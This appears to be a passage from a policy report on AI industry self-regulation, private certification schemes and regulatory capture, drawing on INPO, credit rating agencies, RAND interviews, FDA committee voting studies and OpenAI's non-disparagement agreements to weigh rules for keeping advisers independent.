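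Finally, nuclear operators knew that the NRC, a regulator with inspectors and legal powers, was already watching them. Chemical companies had regulators too, but none of them backed the industry's codes. Rees compared the NRC to a "gorilla in the closet" that INPO could call on when persuasion failed.

INPO also had far fewer members, and government regulation limited competition among them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers. We can't tell from two industries which of these differences mattered most, or whether INPO would have worked without one of them. King and Lenox hypothesised that industry schemes need "informed outsiders" who can investigate individual firms and penalise them. They thought a government agency or private certifiers could do this, as long as they didn't answer to the industry.

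### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets would require companies to hire private certifiers of roughly this kind. For example, a government might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars and license five private regulators, each with its own way of achieving it. One might require data from every car and use machine learning to find dangerous behaviour, while another might test the software before each update. A car company would have to hire one of the five, but could choose which and switch later. The government would give the regulators powers such as imposing fines.

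The private regulators are meant to compete only on price and convenience, because all of them must meet the required accident rate to keep their licences. But one of them could quietly skip half of its tests. Companies would switch to it to save time and money, and the stricter regulators would have to relax their own testing or go out of business. Companies would still have certificates, but these would be weak evidence of safety.

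The main safeguard is that the government checks the results. If cars under one private regulator crash too often, the government can suspend or revoke that regulator's licence. Clark and Hadfield argue that this is easier than ordinary regulation, since an agency might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. The regulators would also have a reason to report rivals who cheat. Clark and Hadfield add that governments might need to cap each regulator's market share, and that regulated firms must not control a regulator, even informally.

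Their own example of credit rating agencies, private companies that grade bonds by risk, shows how this can go wrong. From the 1930s the US government used the agencies' grades in its rules for banks, but it did little to check whether the grades were accurate. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead of the investors who relied on the grades. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top grades to many securities based on risky mortgages, which collapsed soon afterwards. Even then, the agencies were difficult to punish because so many financial rules depended on their grades.

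Clark and Hadfield see more promise in a scheme for medical devices. Manufacturers pay private organisations to audit them, and officials sometimes accompany the auditors to check their work. Five countries accept the results. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Such a market can therefore grow quickly, but it was too early to tell whether the devices had become safer.

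Private regulators would be harder for a government to oversee in frontier AI. Car accidents happen often enough for a government to notice when one regulator's customers have more of them. The worst outcomes feared from AI, such as a model helping someone to cause a pandemic, would ideally never happen, so a lax regulator could have a perfect record for years. A government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which takes much of the expertise it was hoping to get from the regulator. Hadfield and Clark (2023) accept in *Regulatory Markets*, a later version of the proposal, that governments would have to develop the expertise to evaluate the results and make the threat of losing a licence credible.

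There may also be too few labs. Clark and Hadfield concede that two or three companies developing one type of AI could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. A private regulator with only two customers might not survive losing one. The regulators would probably also hire from the labs, and Clark and Hadfield imagined that OpenAI's safety and policy team could leave to become a private regulator. These people would bring knowledge, but they would be overseeing their former colleagues. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market, raises the question of whether these start-ups could avoid being bought by AI companies.

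### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball credits Hadfield and Clark as one of his largest sources of inspiration, but his version is voluntary. A government commission licenses private bodies, which publish safety and security standards and audit labs against them once a year. If a lab passes, people harmed by someone else's use of its models can't sue it for compensation under tort law. For example, if a criminal used the lab's model to steal money, the victims couldn't sue the lab for their losses.

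The protection wouldn't cover a lab that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or damage caused by a model that escaped from the lab's own computers. Ball argues that we already treat other basic technologies this way, since victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also thinks that judges and juries with no particular knowledge of AI would set its safety standards badly and unpredictably. But some victims would lose a way to get compensation, and labs would lose one reason to prevent misuse beyond what the standards require.

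Labs have an even clearer reason to look for a lax certifier here, because the legal protection is the same whoever grants it. Ball proposes making a certifier's customers depend on one another. If labs A and B both choose the most lenient certifier and B's poorly supervised model causes a disaster, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, which would end A's legal protection as well as B's. A therefore has a reason to avoid lenient certifiers and careless fellow customers. This somewhat resembles the arrangement among nuclear operators, except that the labs would share the loss of legal protection instead of a bill for damages.

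Ball calls revoking a certifier's licence a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct, but it may be too blunt to use. If most of the leading labs chose the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits, including labs that had done nothing wrong. Officials might well hesitate, as they did with the credit rating agencies. The labs could anticipate this, which would make sharing a certifier their safest choice. A cap on each certifier's market share, which Clark and Hadfield suggest for their own design, would help, though a handful of labs can't be divided among many certifiers.

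Because the scheme is voluntary, labs could leave a strict certifier for a more lenient one or go without certification. Ball sees the option to go without as an advantage, since labs' choices show whether the scheme is better than relying on lawsuits. But those choices show only what labs prefer, and the public might prefer something else.

Ball also recognises that certifiers would need staff from the industry, some of whom might have financial ties to a lab. He suggests requiring these staff to sell their shares, keeping recent lab employees off the boards, or limiting the proportion of staff from industry. Ball disclosed a tie of his own, a fellowship at Fathom. This nonprofit turned the idea into model legislation and sponsored a version in California that is now a voluntary state scheme.

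AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most of these plans the labs would choose and pay whoever certifies them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that judged a lab too generously would have to pay for the resulting harm. Insurance also helped discipline nuclear operators. But insurers would have to put a price on unprecedented disasters, and a bad enough disaster could bankrupt the insurer before it paid.

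### Does AI meet the conditions?

The AI industry has some of what made INPO work. There are few leading labs, their staff understand one another's systems, and each would probably suffer politically if another's model caused a catastrophe. But unlike nuclear operators, the labs don't share the bill for damages from one another's accidents, and a smaller accident at one lab might send its customers to a competitor. The labs also compete much harder than the nuclear operators did, and a lab could lose its lead if it were delayed by a few months.

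Outsiders also have less information about AI labs than they had about chemical companies. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims because the law made factories publish their emissions, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. There is no comparable public record of how every lab's safeguards perform from year to year. The threat of law is real in Europe, where the European Commission can fine labs, but weaker in the United States, where the White House accord is voluntary and a bill to require licensed auditors for the largest developers has not become law.

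Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how competition can weaken a voluntary rule. In the first version, published in 2023, the company promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for what its models could do. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans for safety work and reports on risk.

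Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one careful lab might make the world less safe, because less careful labs would carry on and set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its competitors kept going. This argument is serious because, if the danger comes from whichever lab is least careful, one lab's pause protects people only when the others also stop or are far behind.

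Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, told TIME that he understood the change but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Another possible objection is that Anthropic had competitors in 2023 and made the promise anyway. A promise to pause is most useful when the race is close and every developer is tempted to neglect safety, but the new version lets Anthropic continue under those conditions.

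Anthropic can still choose to pause, and dropping the promise doesn't show that it has become reckless. But the case supports the worry about speed. The company rewrote its most demanding rule without needing a regulator's approval or risking a penalty. It knew more about its models than any regulator did and had written the rule itself, but it still dropped the promise once keeping it looked too burdensome.

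Four months later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a rule that would bind everyone. He called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, with the government able to block or reverse a release, in an essay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length. This fits the reason for dropping the pledge, because a company that would fall behind if it stopped alone may sincerely want a law that makes its rivals stop too. Such a law could also suit a large lab that can easily pay for the tests.

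Amodei's model was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Clark and Hadfield had used the FAA as a warning. It let Boeing choose and manage many of the employees who checked Boeing's aircraft on the agency's behalf, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had the legal power it needed to supervise this work. But Clark and Hadfield cite a government report that in 2014 one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff who did work for the agency, and reviewed the work of nine.

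## How can industry advice bend policy away from the public interest?

The US aviation agency relied on Boeing's employees because it had too few inspectors of its own. Officials who write AI rules similarly depend on labs for facts, and sometimes for ideas and staff. This dependence can lead to rules that serve the industry even when everyone involved is honest. Ball makes the general point that capture need not involve corruption.

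Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only when it brings about a policy that goes against the public interest. A bad AI law that legislators write without any help from companies is an ordinary mistake, and a lab that persuades them to drop a useless test has given them good advice. Most of the research covers whether labs have influence, but showing capture also requires evidence that the resulting policy goes against the public interest.

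### Influence without bribery

A company that defines a policy problem can limit the debate to details. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and several labs made voluntary commitments at the White House. Some experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues believed that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation, because legislators then start from what the labs already do. This effect on legislators is alleged rather than documented. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

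Labs also supply much of the information that officials use. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published much less about the model than it had about earlier ones, and withheld its size and the contents of its training data. OpenAI cited competition and safety, which are both plausible reasons, but an official who wanted the withheld information still had to ask the company for it.

Companies can also influence policy more slowly, by funding research. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes large technology companies as major sponsors of conferences on the harms of algorithms, including FAccT, and as employers of many of the organisers and participants. The sponsorship is documented, but the claim that it makes research kinder to companies is an allegation. The paper itself appeared at FAccT, so sponsors evidently can't keep all criticism out.

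Companies can benefit without changing a researcher's mind. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described firms supporting people who already sincerely agree with them. A firm can invite such a professor onto an advisory board, endow a post or pay for time away from teaching. The professor remains honest but becomes better known than an equally able colleague who disagrees. The same could happen with a lab's outside policy advisers, and reading their work for signs of bias wouldn't reveal it.

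Prestige helps companies influence journalists as well as officials. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of New York Times coverage that found 67% of quotes came from technology company representatives and 6% from civil society. Some interviewees alleged that politicians adopt executives' views partly because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Lab engineers often know more than their critics about how a model works, but that doesn't make them better judges of how much risk the public should accept.

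Industry influence is hardest to notice when it shapes what officials take for granted. Politico reported in 2023 that companies including Google and Microsoft helped fund congressional staff who worked on AI. One interviewee thought that extra technical staff made an office somewhat less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. If so, the staff may be recognising unworkable ideas, or they may have absorbed the industry's view of what is reasonable, and the politicians they work for might not be able to tell which.

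Industry also tries to influence policy through ordinary lobbying. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, and industry had hired 85% of them.

### What 17 interviews can show

For their study at RAND, Wei and colleagues held 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was with a group, so they spoke to more than 17 people. They found experts through relevant institutions, published lists, web searches and referrals, and deliberately invited people with different backgrounds and ideologies. They did not contact anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models.

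Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff and five with academics or other researchers. The remaining ten were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. Wei asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it. He then showed interviewees a list of possible channels of influence, invited additions, and asked which channels mattered most in AI policy. Wei and colleagues report how many interviews identified each one:

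| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, appear at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what to reveal, withhold or emphasise | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for their expertise or fame | 7 |
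| Media capture | Influence journalists and their coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money to campaigns, or favours to officials | 4 |

The experts seemed to worry more about ideas and access than about gifts, so rules on donations would not address most of their concerns. Only one expert mentioned companies flooding officials with information, and nobody mentioned private threats. The experts disagreed about the revolving door, and the findings from studies of SEC lawyers and patent examiners also differ.

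Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none at all. Some feared rules that served certain goals at the expense of others. Fewer worried about enforcement. One recalled that Facebook had enabled housing advertisements targeted by race, and said that enforcers hadn't understood what was happening, so they had let technology companies break some long-standing rules for up to ten years.

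The interviewees in Wei and colleagues' study named 14 goals for AI regulation. People who disagree about the goals will disagree about whether a given law goes against the public interest, even if they agree on who lobbied for it. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it had.

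Their main remedy is to give governments and civil society more technical expertise, so that both depend less on companies. They also suggest public computing infrastructure, research funding from outside industry, independent review of rules, and earlier access to policymaking for other groups. One expert thought the period before a proposal is drafted might be the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like. For the revolving door, they propose stricter ethics rules, better-trained ethics offices and higher pay for regulators. Most interviewees doubted that transparency alone would be enough, and many saw no good targeted remedy for cultural influences such as status.

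These results measure perceived influence. There was strong agreement about agenda-setting, in 15 of 17 interviews, but we can't infer how far it moved any law, because nobody observed what officials would have done without it. The list of channels may have prompted some answers. The sample wasn't random, and people who attend the same policy events may repeat the same stories. Wei and colleagues set out to study harmful influence, so they left out cases where industry's help benefited the public. Interviews were still a sensible method, since much of this influence happens at dinners and in private meetings that leave no public record.

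Birhane and colleagues defined 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification for capture, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

The totals depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection their own experts had assembled, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. Two people coded each article, and before discussing their answers they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The list also includes plain lawbreaking, such as violating copyright, which may be serious but isn't necessarily capture. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

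### Who brings evidence to regulators?

When US agencies publish a proposed rule or a request for information, anyone may respond. These written comments leave a much better record than conversations over dinner do. One worry is that companies gain control of the process by submitting more technical material than anyone else can produce or check.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested part of this idea using comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. All 40 strongly concerned AI and had led to some government response. They drew 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, near-duplicates from mass campaigns and supplementary files, which left 2,664. Companies submitted 709 of the remaining comments, more than any other type of commenter.

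A language model then extracted the sources that the comments cited. About four-fifths of the citations it extracted were correct when checked against comments the researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They compared types of commenter using a statistical model that controlled for the length of each comment and allowed for differences between organisations and between requests.

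A company's comment of typical length cited about four sources. In comments of the same length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies did. Companies mostly cited websites. The researchers don't know what was on those sites, which could include serious technical reports.

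Tran and colleagues also checked whether companies cited their own work unusually often, and found that they didn't. More than half of all commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. About 42% of citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share didn't differ reliably between types of commenter.

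Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with evidence. But citations are a poor measure of the information that gives labs their advantage. A lab may describe its own unpublished tests, which it can't cite, or share its evidence in a private meeting instead. The business category also includes all kinds of companies, not just AI developers.

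We also don't know whether the evidence changed any rule. Tran and colleagues couldn't test this, because many of the requests haven't yet led to regulation. They cite earlier research which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields. If the same is true of AI, companies are influencing rules while citing fewer sources, which would suggest that regulators respond to who is commenting as well as to the evidence they offer.

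Tran and colleagues also call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen the range of options before an official, and companies "issue advocates", who narrow it. That goes beyond their data, which count sources but do not record what each comment recommended. A campaign group could cite 50 papers in support of a single policy.

### Safety arguments against oversight

A lab can also argue against a law by pointing to its own safety work. Yew and Judge (2025) analyse how this might happen in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, building on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that the designers of file-sharing networks used code to reduce the burden of copyright law. They distinguish technology that helps a company avoid an existing law from technology that helps it change a future one.

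One cited example of avoidance is a 2018 deal in which Google and Mastercard used encryption to match the online advertisements people saw with what they bought in shops. Google argued that neither company could see the other's personally identifiable information. Privacy laws mostly apply to such information, so encryption may have reduced the companies' legal duties while still letting Google learn which advertisements worked.

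Labs test their own models and publish "if-then" commitments to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Yew and Judge argue that this presents the lab as the technical authority and draws attention towards voluntary standards. They compare it to firefighters burning a strip of land so that a wildfire has nothing left to consume.

Labs have also argued that legislation should wait because these tests are immature. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that their immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that public efforts should go into developing the tests further. A company could in principle argue both that its tests are good enough to make a law unnecessary and that they are too new for a law to require.

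Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety work is fake or useless. A test can protect the public and also help a lab fend off regulation. But this makes their theory hard to disprove, since any safety work a lab publishes could count as an attempt to prevent a law. Better evidence would be a case where a legislator weakened a rule because a lab already followed a voluntary practice. The public would then lose protection if the lab later dropped the practice, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

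Amodei's argument was also reasonable on its merits. The Partnership on AI, which had no model to sell, described outside auditing as an open challenge in its deployment guidance. And "too early" implies that a later date might be acceptable. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory outside tests. This fits the view that he had meant what he wrote, although Anthropic's commercial position had also changed by then.

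### Weaker rules or a moat?

People who accuse labs of capture disagree about what the labs want. Some think labs try to weaken or delay rules, and they usually cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it could slow progress and drive companies out of the state, and that the federal government should make such rules. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes large parts of the tech industry as fighting even this narrow measure as hard as they could. The governor vetoed the bill.

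Anthropic asked for changes instead. Legislators accepted some of them, including removing the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The changes could be seen as weakening the bill or as making it workable, and the fact that legislators accepted them doesn't show which view is right.

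Others think labs want strict rules because their rivals can't afford to follow them. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned of such "moat digging". The theory behind it, set out in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), is that a few large companies gain a lot from a favourable rule, while its costs are spread over millions of people who each lose too little to organise against it. Dickinson therefore expects laws written for a specific technology to favour established companies, and prefers general law, such as that on fraud and negligence.

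This explains why large companies have the most influence, but not how they will use it. They could also use it to block a law altogether. Other industries can organise too. Ball lists education, healthcare, law and the media among the groups whose interests AI may threaten, so a rule that harms AI companies could also be a product of special interests.

Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed the use of AI rules to affect competition. One thought labs weren't yet seeking protection from competitors because they hadn't commercialised their products, but the leading labs now have. Another thought legal barriers hardly mattered when training a model might cost a billion dollars. This argument is stronger, but it applies less to companies that build on open models or find cheaper ways to train.

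The two theories can also be true of the same rule, because a rule can be weak for a large company but severe for a small one. One interviewee suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. A lab with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, or nothing extra if it already did the work, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half of its revenue.

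Statements in favour of regulation can't distinguish between the theories, because a lab might make them in either case. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The details of what a lab asks for are better evidence:

| What to check | If the lab wants weaker rules | If the lab wants to shut out rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | It asks for a threshold or exemption that spares its own models | It asks to include smaller developers or open models |
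| What compliance costs | It resists duties that would change its own conduct | It supports expensive duties that it already meets |
| How it treats actual bills | It supports regulation in general but opposes each bill | It supports bills and opposes help for smaller firms |
| What happens to other laws | It wants a mild national law to replace stricter state laws | It wants a licence that established labs can get first |

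A lab that sincerely wants safer AI should accept rules that burden it more than they burden its rivals, and should keep supporting them when others write the details.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is fairly good evidence that it did not want that law. It is weaker evidence against the theory that OpenAI wants regulation to hold back competitors. The bill's $100 million threshold would have spared most small competitors, so the bill offered OpenAI little protection from them. OpenAI might have opposed it even if it would have welcomed a more useful barrier.

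### The calls for binding rules in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Anthropic had proposed mandatory tests in June, and in September Amodei asked for the exemption from competition law that prompted Ferguson's remark. These calls are hard to reconcile with the simple theory that leading labs want no binding rules. Under Anthropic's proposal the government could block the release of a powerful model, and the labs with the most powerful models would face that risk first.

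The industry also seems to have had no single position on SAFA, the labs' proposed standards body. If the anonymous accounts are right, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a public authority above it, while Meta and Nvidia executives helped to prevent one.

The moat theory is more plausible. A rule that covers only the most powerful models spares small firms at first, but if the threshold stays fixed while training becomes cheaper, the rule will eventually cover them too. SAFA's standards could also burden developers of open models who had no part in writing them. An exemption from competition law could help the labs whether or not it made AI safer, because companies that agree to slow down together face less pressure from one another. But labs whose concern about safety was entirely sincere would need the exemption too, so their motive can't be inferred from the request.

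OpenAI's preference for national rules is also ambiguous. It preferred federal rules in 2024, when California was considering a state law. A national law could add to state requirements or override them, and a mandatory law that replaced stricter state laws would leave the labs with fewer duties. The text of a bill would show which of these OpenAI supports, as would its private requests for amendments if it published them.

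On balance, the calls are evidence against the weakening theory, at least for Anthropic, but they don't settle whether the moat theory is right. They are also easy to make, because a company can ask for a law that it doesn't expect Congress to pass. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the voluntary White House accord before the month ended, although they may also have wanted binding rules.

### When a charge of capture should matter

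A proposal can be sound even when a charge of regulatory capture is well founded. If a lab suggests that every developer should report serious accidents, whether the rule helps the public depends on what developers report and what officials do with the reports, whatever the lab's motive.

Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve the accuser's interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture. They also cite a study of Boston, where such claims helped justify deregulating taxis and ride-hailing. A company that wants no AI rules has reason to describe every proposal as a way to protect its competitors.

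A conflict of interest should lower our trust in someone when we have to take their word for something. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a proposed safety test is impractical. A lab that dislikes the test would call it impractical nine times out of ten if it were, but also eight times out of ten if it weren't. The lab's objection should therefore raise the official's estimate only to about 53%. An engineer with no stake in the answer might object nine times out of ten if the test were impractical, but only one time out of ten if it weren't. Her objection should raise the estimate from 50% to 90%.

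The lab in this example may be telling the truth, and it may know more than the engineer. But its objection is weak evidence, because it would probably have objected whether or not the objection was sound. By the same reasoning, a lab deserves more trust when it admits something that hurts it, such as a failed test of its own model.

A conflict of interest matters more when outsiders can check less of the proposal. They can examine a published argument about licences or liability for themselves, but they need to be much more careful with a claim that rests on a lab's private data or a proposal that lets the lab set the thresholds later. Before agreeing to such a proposal, an official could ask to see the data, have someone without ties to the lab repeat the test, or write the threshold into the rule.

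## Which rules can keep advisers and committee members independent?

When an official discounts a lab's advice, the adviser's tie to the lab remains. Several rules are meant to remove such ties, or at least to limit what a person can do with them. Each rule covers only some ties, which is easiest to see by applying all the rules to the same person.

Suppose an adviser on a government committee holds $2 million in a lab's shares. The committee is considering a safety rule that would probably reduce the lab's value by 1%, in which case the adviser would lose $20,000. The adviser also used to work at the lab, has friends there and might like to go back. Real stakes are harder to calculate because nobody knows what a rule will do to a share price. A rule that prevents a disaster could raise it.

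### Disclosure

The adviser could declare the shares. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. It takes little effort and lets the committee keep its expert. But the adviser still stands to lose $20,000, so disclosure helps only if the other members allow for the bias or the adviser takes more care because people know about the shares.

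In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether this happens. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Each got advice from another volunteer who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and only some of the people they advised knew about that incentive.

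Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16.50 per jar on average. Those who gained when the person they advised guessed high suggested about $20 if that incentive was secret and about $24 if it was disclosed. People who knew about the incentive discounted the advice more, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two possible reasons why advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may exaggerate because they expect others to discount what they say, or they may feel that having warned people gives them moral permission to be less careful.

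The coin-jar game differs from a government committee in several ways. The players were students who could win only small sums and had no professional reputation to protect, while a policy adviser who exaggerates may face an expert who knows better. Cain and Banker (2020) report in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that laboratory results are mixed, and that some suggest feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. They doubt the reassuring experiments because many of them made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. An adviser who owns shares in an AI lab is more likely to believe their own advice than to lie deliberately.

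In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report a later coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to consider. They too concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Members of a government committee don't compete for clients, so competition can't replace disclosure there.

Advisers and committee members should still declare their ties, because nobody can enforce the other rules without knowing what shares they hold. But a declaration is more useful to someone who can act on it, such as an official who can give the task to another expert, than to a reader who can only guess how much to discount the advice.

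### Recusal and selling the shares

A recused adviser stays out of the committee's work on the rule. They keep the $20,000 stake but can't vote to protect it. The committee loses their knowledge, though it could let them answer factual questions and then leave before the discussion.

Recusal suits judges because each lawsuit is separate and has named parties. Policy work is harder to divide into separate decisions. An adviser who stays out of the vote may have written the definition of a "frontier model" a year earlier, and that definition might determine whether the rule applies to their lab. Colleagues may also know what the absent adviser thinks and not want to upset them.

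Selling the shares reduces the stake from $20,000 to nothing, so the adviser can take part in everything. The sale has to come before the work starts, because an adviser who plans to sell next year still cares about the price. Selling may also be difficult, because a private company's shares don't trade on a stock exchange and staff often have to wait until the company arranges a sale. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the investments, doesn't solve the problem immediately, because the adviser knows what it held at the start.

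Selling the shares also doesn't end an adviser's friendships at the lab or remove the possibility of a job there. The job could easily matter more than the shares. Suppose the lab would pay the adviser $300,000 a year more than anyone else would, and that supporting the rule reduces the chance of an offer by ten percentage points. Supporting the rule would then cost the adviser an expected $30,000 for the first year alone.

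### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is meant to reduce that $30,000. If the adviser can't work for a lab for two years after leaving the committee, a job becomes a less attractive reward. The lab may have new managers by then, and the adviser's inside knowledge will be out of date. But the adviser can still hope for a job in the third year, and the rule doesn't affect the shares.

Many rules meant to keep advisers independent restrict less than people assume. US law, for example, generally bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, but it doesn't stop them from joining a company the agency oversees and advising colleagues there without contacting the agency themselves.

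A waiting period can also apply before a former lab employee joins a public body. This gives friendships and habits of thought some time to fade, but an employee who keeps $2 million in shares will still have a financial interest in the lab after a two-year wait.

The drawback of banning work for industry is that public bodies lose talent, as Tabakovic and Wollmann warned in their study of patent examiners. The problem is worse in AI, because a ban on working for the few leading labs would close off much of the job market for a specialist in frontier models. Knowledge of the newest systems also goes out of date quickly, so an expert's knowledge would become less useful while the public body waited for them.

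### Limits on industry seats and money

A committee can also allow some members with ties to AI labs but limit their number. If lab employees and shareholders may hold only 4 of 12 seats, they need three other members to reach a majority of seven. The limit doesn't change our adviser's $20,000 stake, but it reduces the influence of their vote.

The best evidence on committee votes comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks panels of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members' declared financial ties with whether they voted for the company whose drug was under review.

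Members with ties only to that company had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. If a member with no ties would support the company half the time, a member with ties only to that company would support it about 60% of the time. For members who had sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were about five times those of members with no ties, which would raise 50% to about 83%. But members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not differ reliably from members with no ties.

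These findings are associations, and companies may invite experts who already like their drugs. The FDA had also screened the members, so the study covers only conflicts the agency was willing to accept. And a biased vote doesn't always change the result. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004 and found that excluding members with conflicts would often have narrowed the majority in favour of a drug but would not have reversed any outcome.

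The finding about multiple ties doesn't support choosing advisers who work with several AI labs when a committee is deciding on a rule that affects them all. Approval of one company's drug may hurt its competitors, so an adviser's ties to both could cancel out. But a safety rule for all frontier models would cost every lab money. An adviser with $2 million in each of three labs would lose $60,000 from our 1% rule, so the extra ties make the conflict worse.

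A cap on industry seats also requires someone to decide who counts as industry. Under the Partnership on AI's board rule, for instance, an OpenAI employee almost certainly counted as a nonprofit director. Drug committees have a related problem. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has policies on its scientific members' conflicts of interest but has paid less attention to members who represent patients and consumers. Some of these representatives have ties to organisations that take money from drug companies. A civil society seat on an AI committee could have the same problem if a lab funds the member's charity.

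Limits on funding work in a similar way. If no company may provide more than 10% of a committee's budget, the committee can survive losing any one company's funding. That protects it when it offends a single lab, but not when it proposes something all its corporate donors dislike.

### Published dissents and the freedom to criticise

Suppose our adviser persuades the committee to drop the rule. A member who disagrees could publish their reasons, so that officials and outsiders can check both arguments. Published dissent makes a weak argument riskier to use, although it doesn't remove any ties. Publishing votes by name also helps, and Pham-Kanter's study depended on such records. Members may speak less frankly if they expect publicity, but a committee can publish votes and reasons while keeping its discussions private.

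Dissent is of little use if members have agreed not to criticise a lab. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

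Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried executives' signatures, including his. The documents show that the terms were part of the company's formal paperwork, though they don't prove that he had read them closely.

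Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where those terms also bound the company, and said it would drop such terms from its standard exit papers. OpenAI made these changes only after one former employee had been willing to give up a large sum and journalists had obtained the documents.

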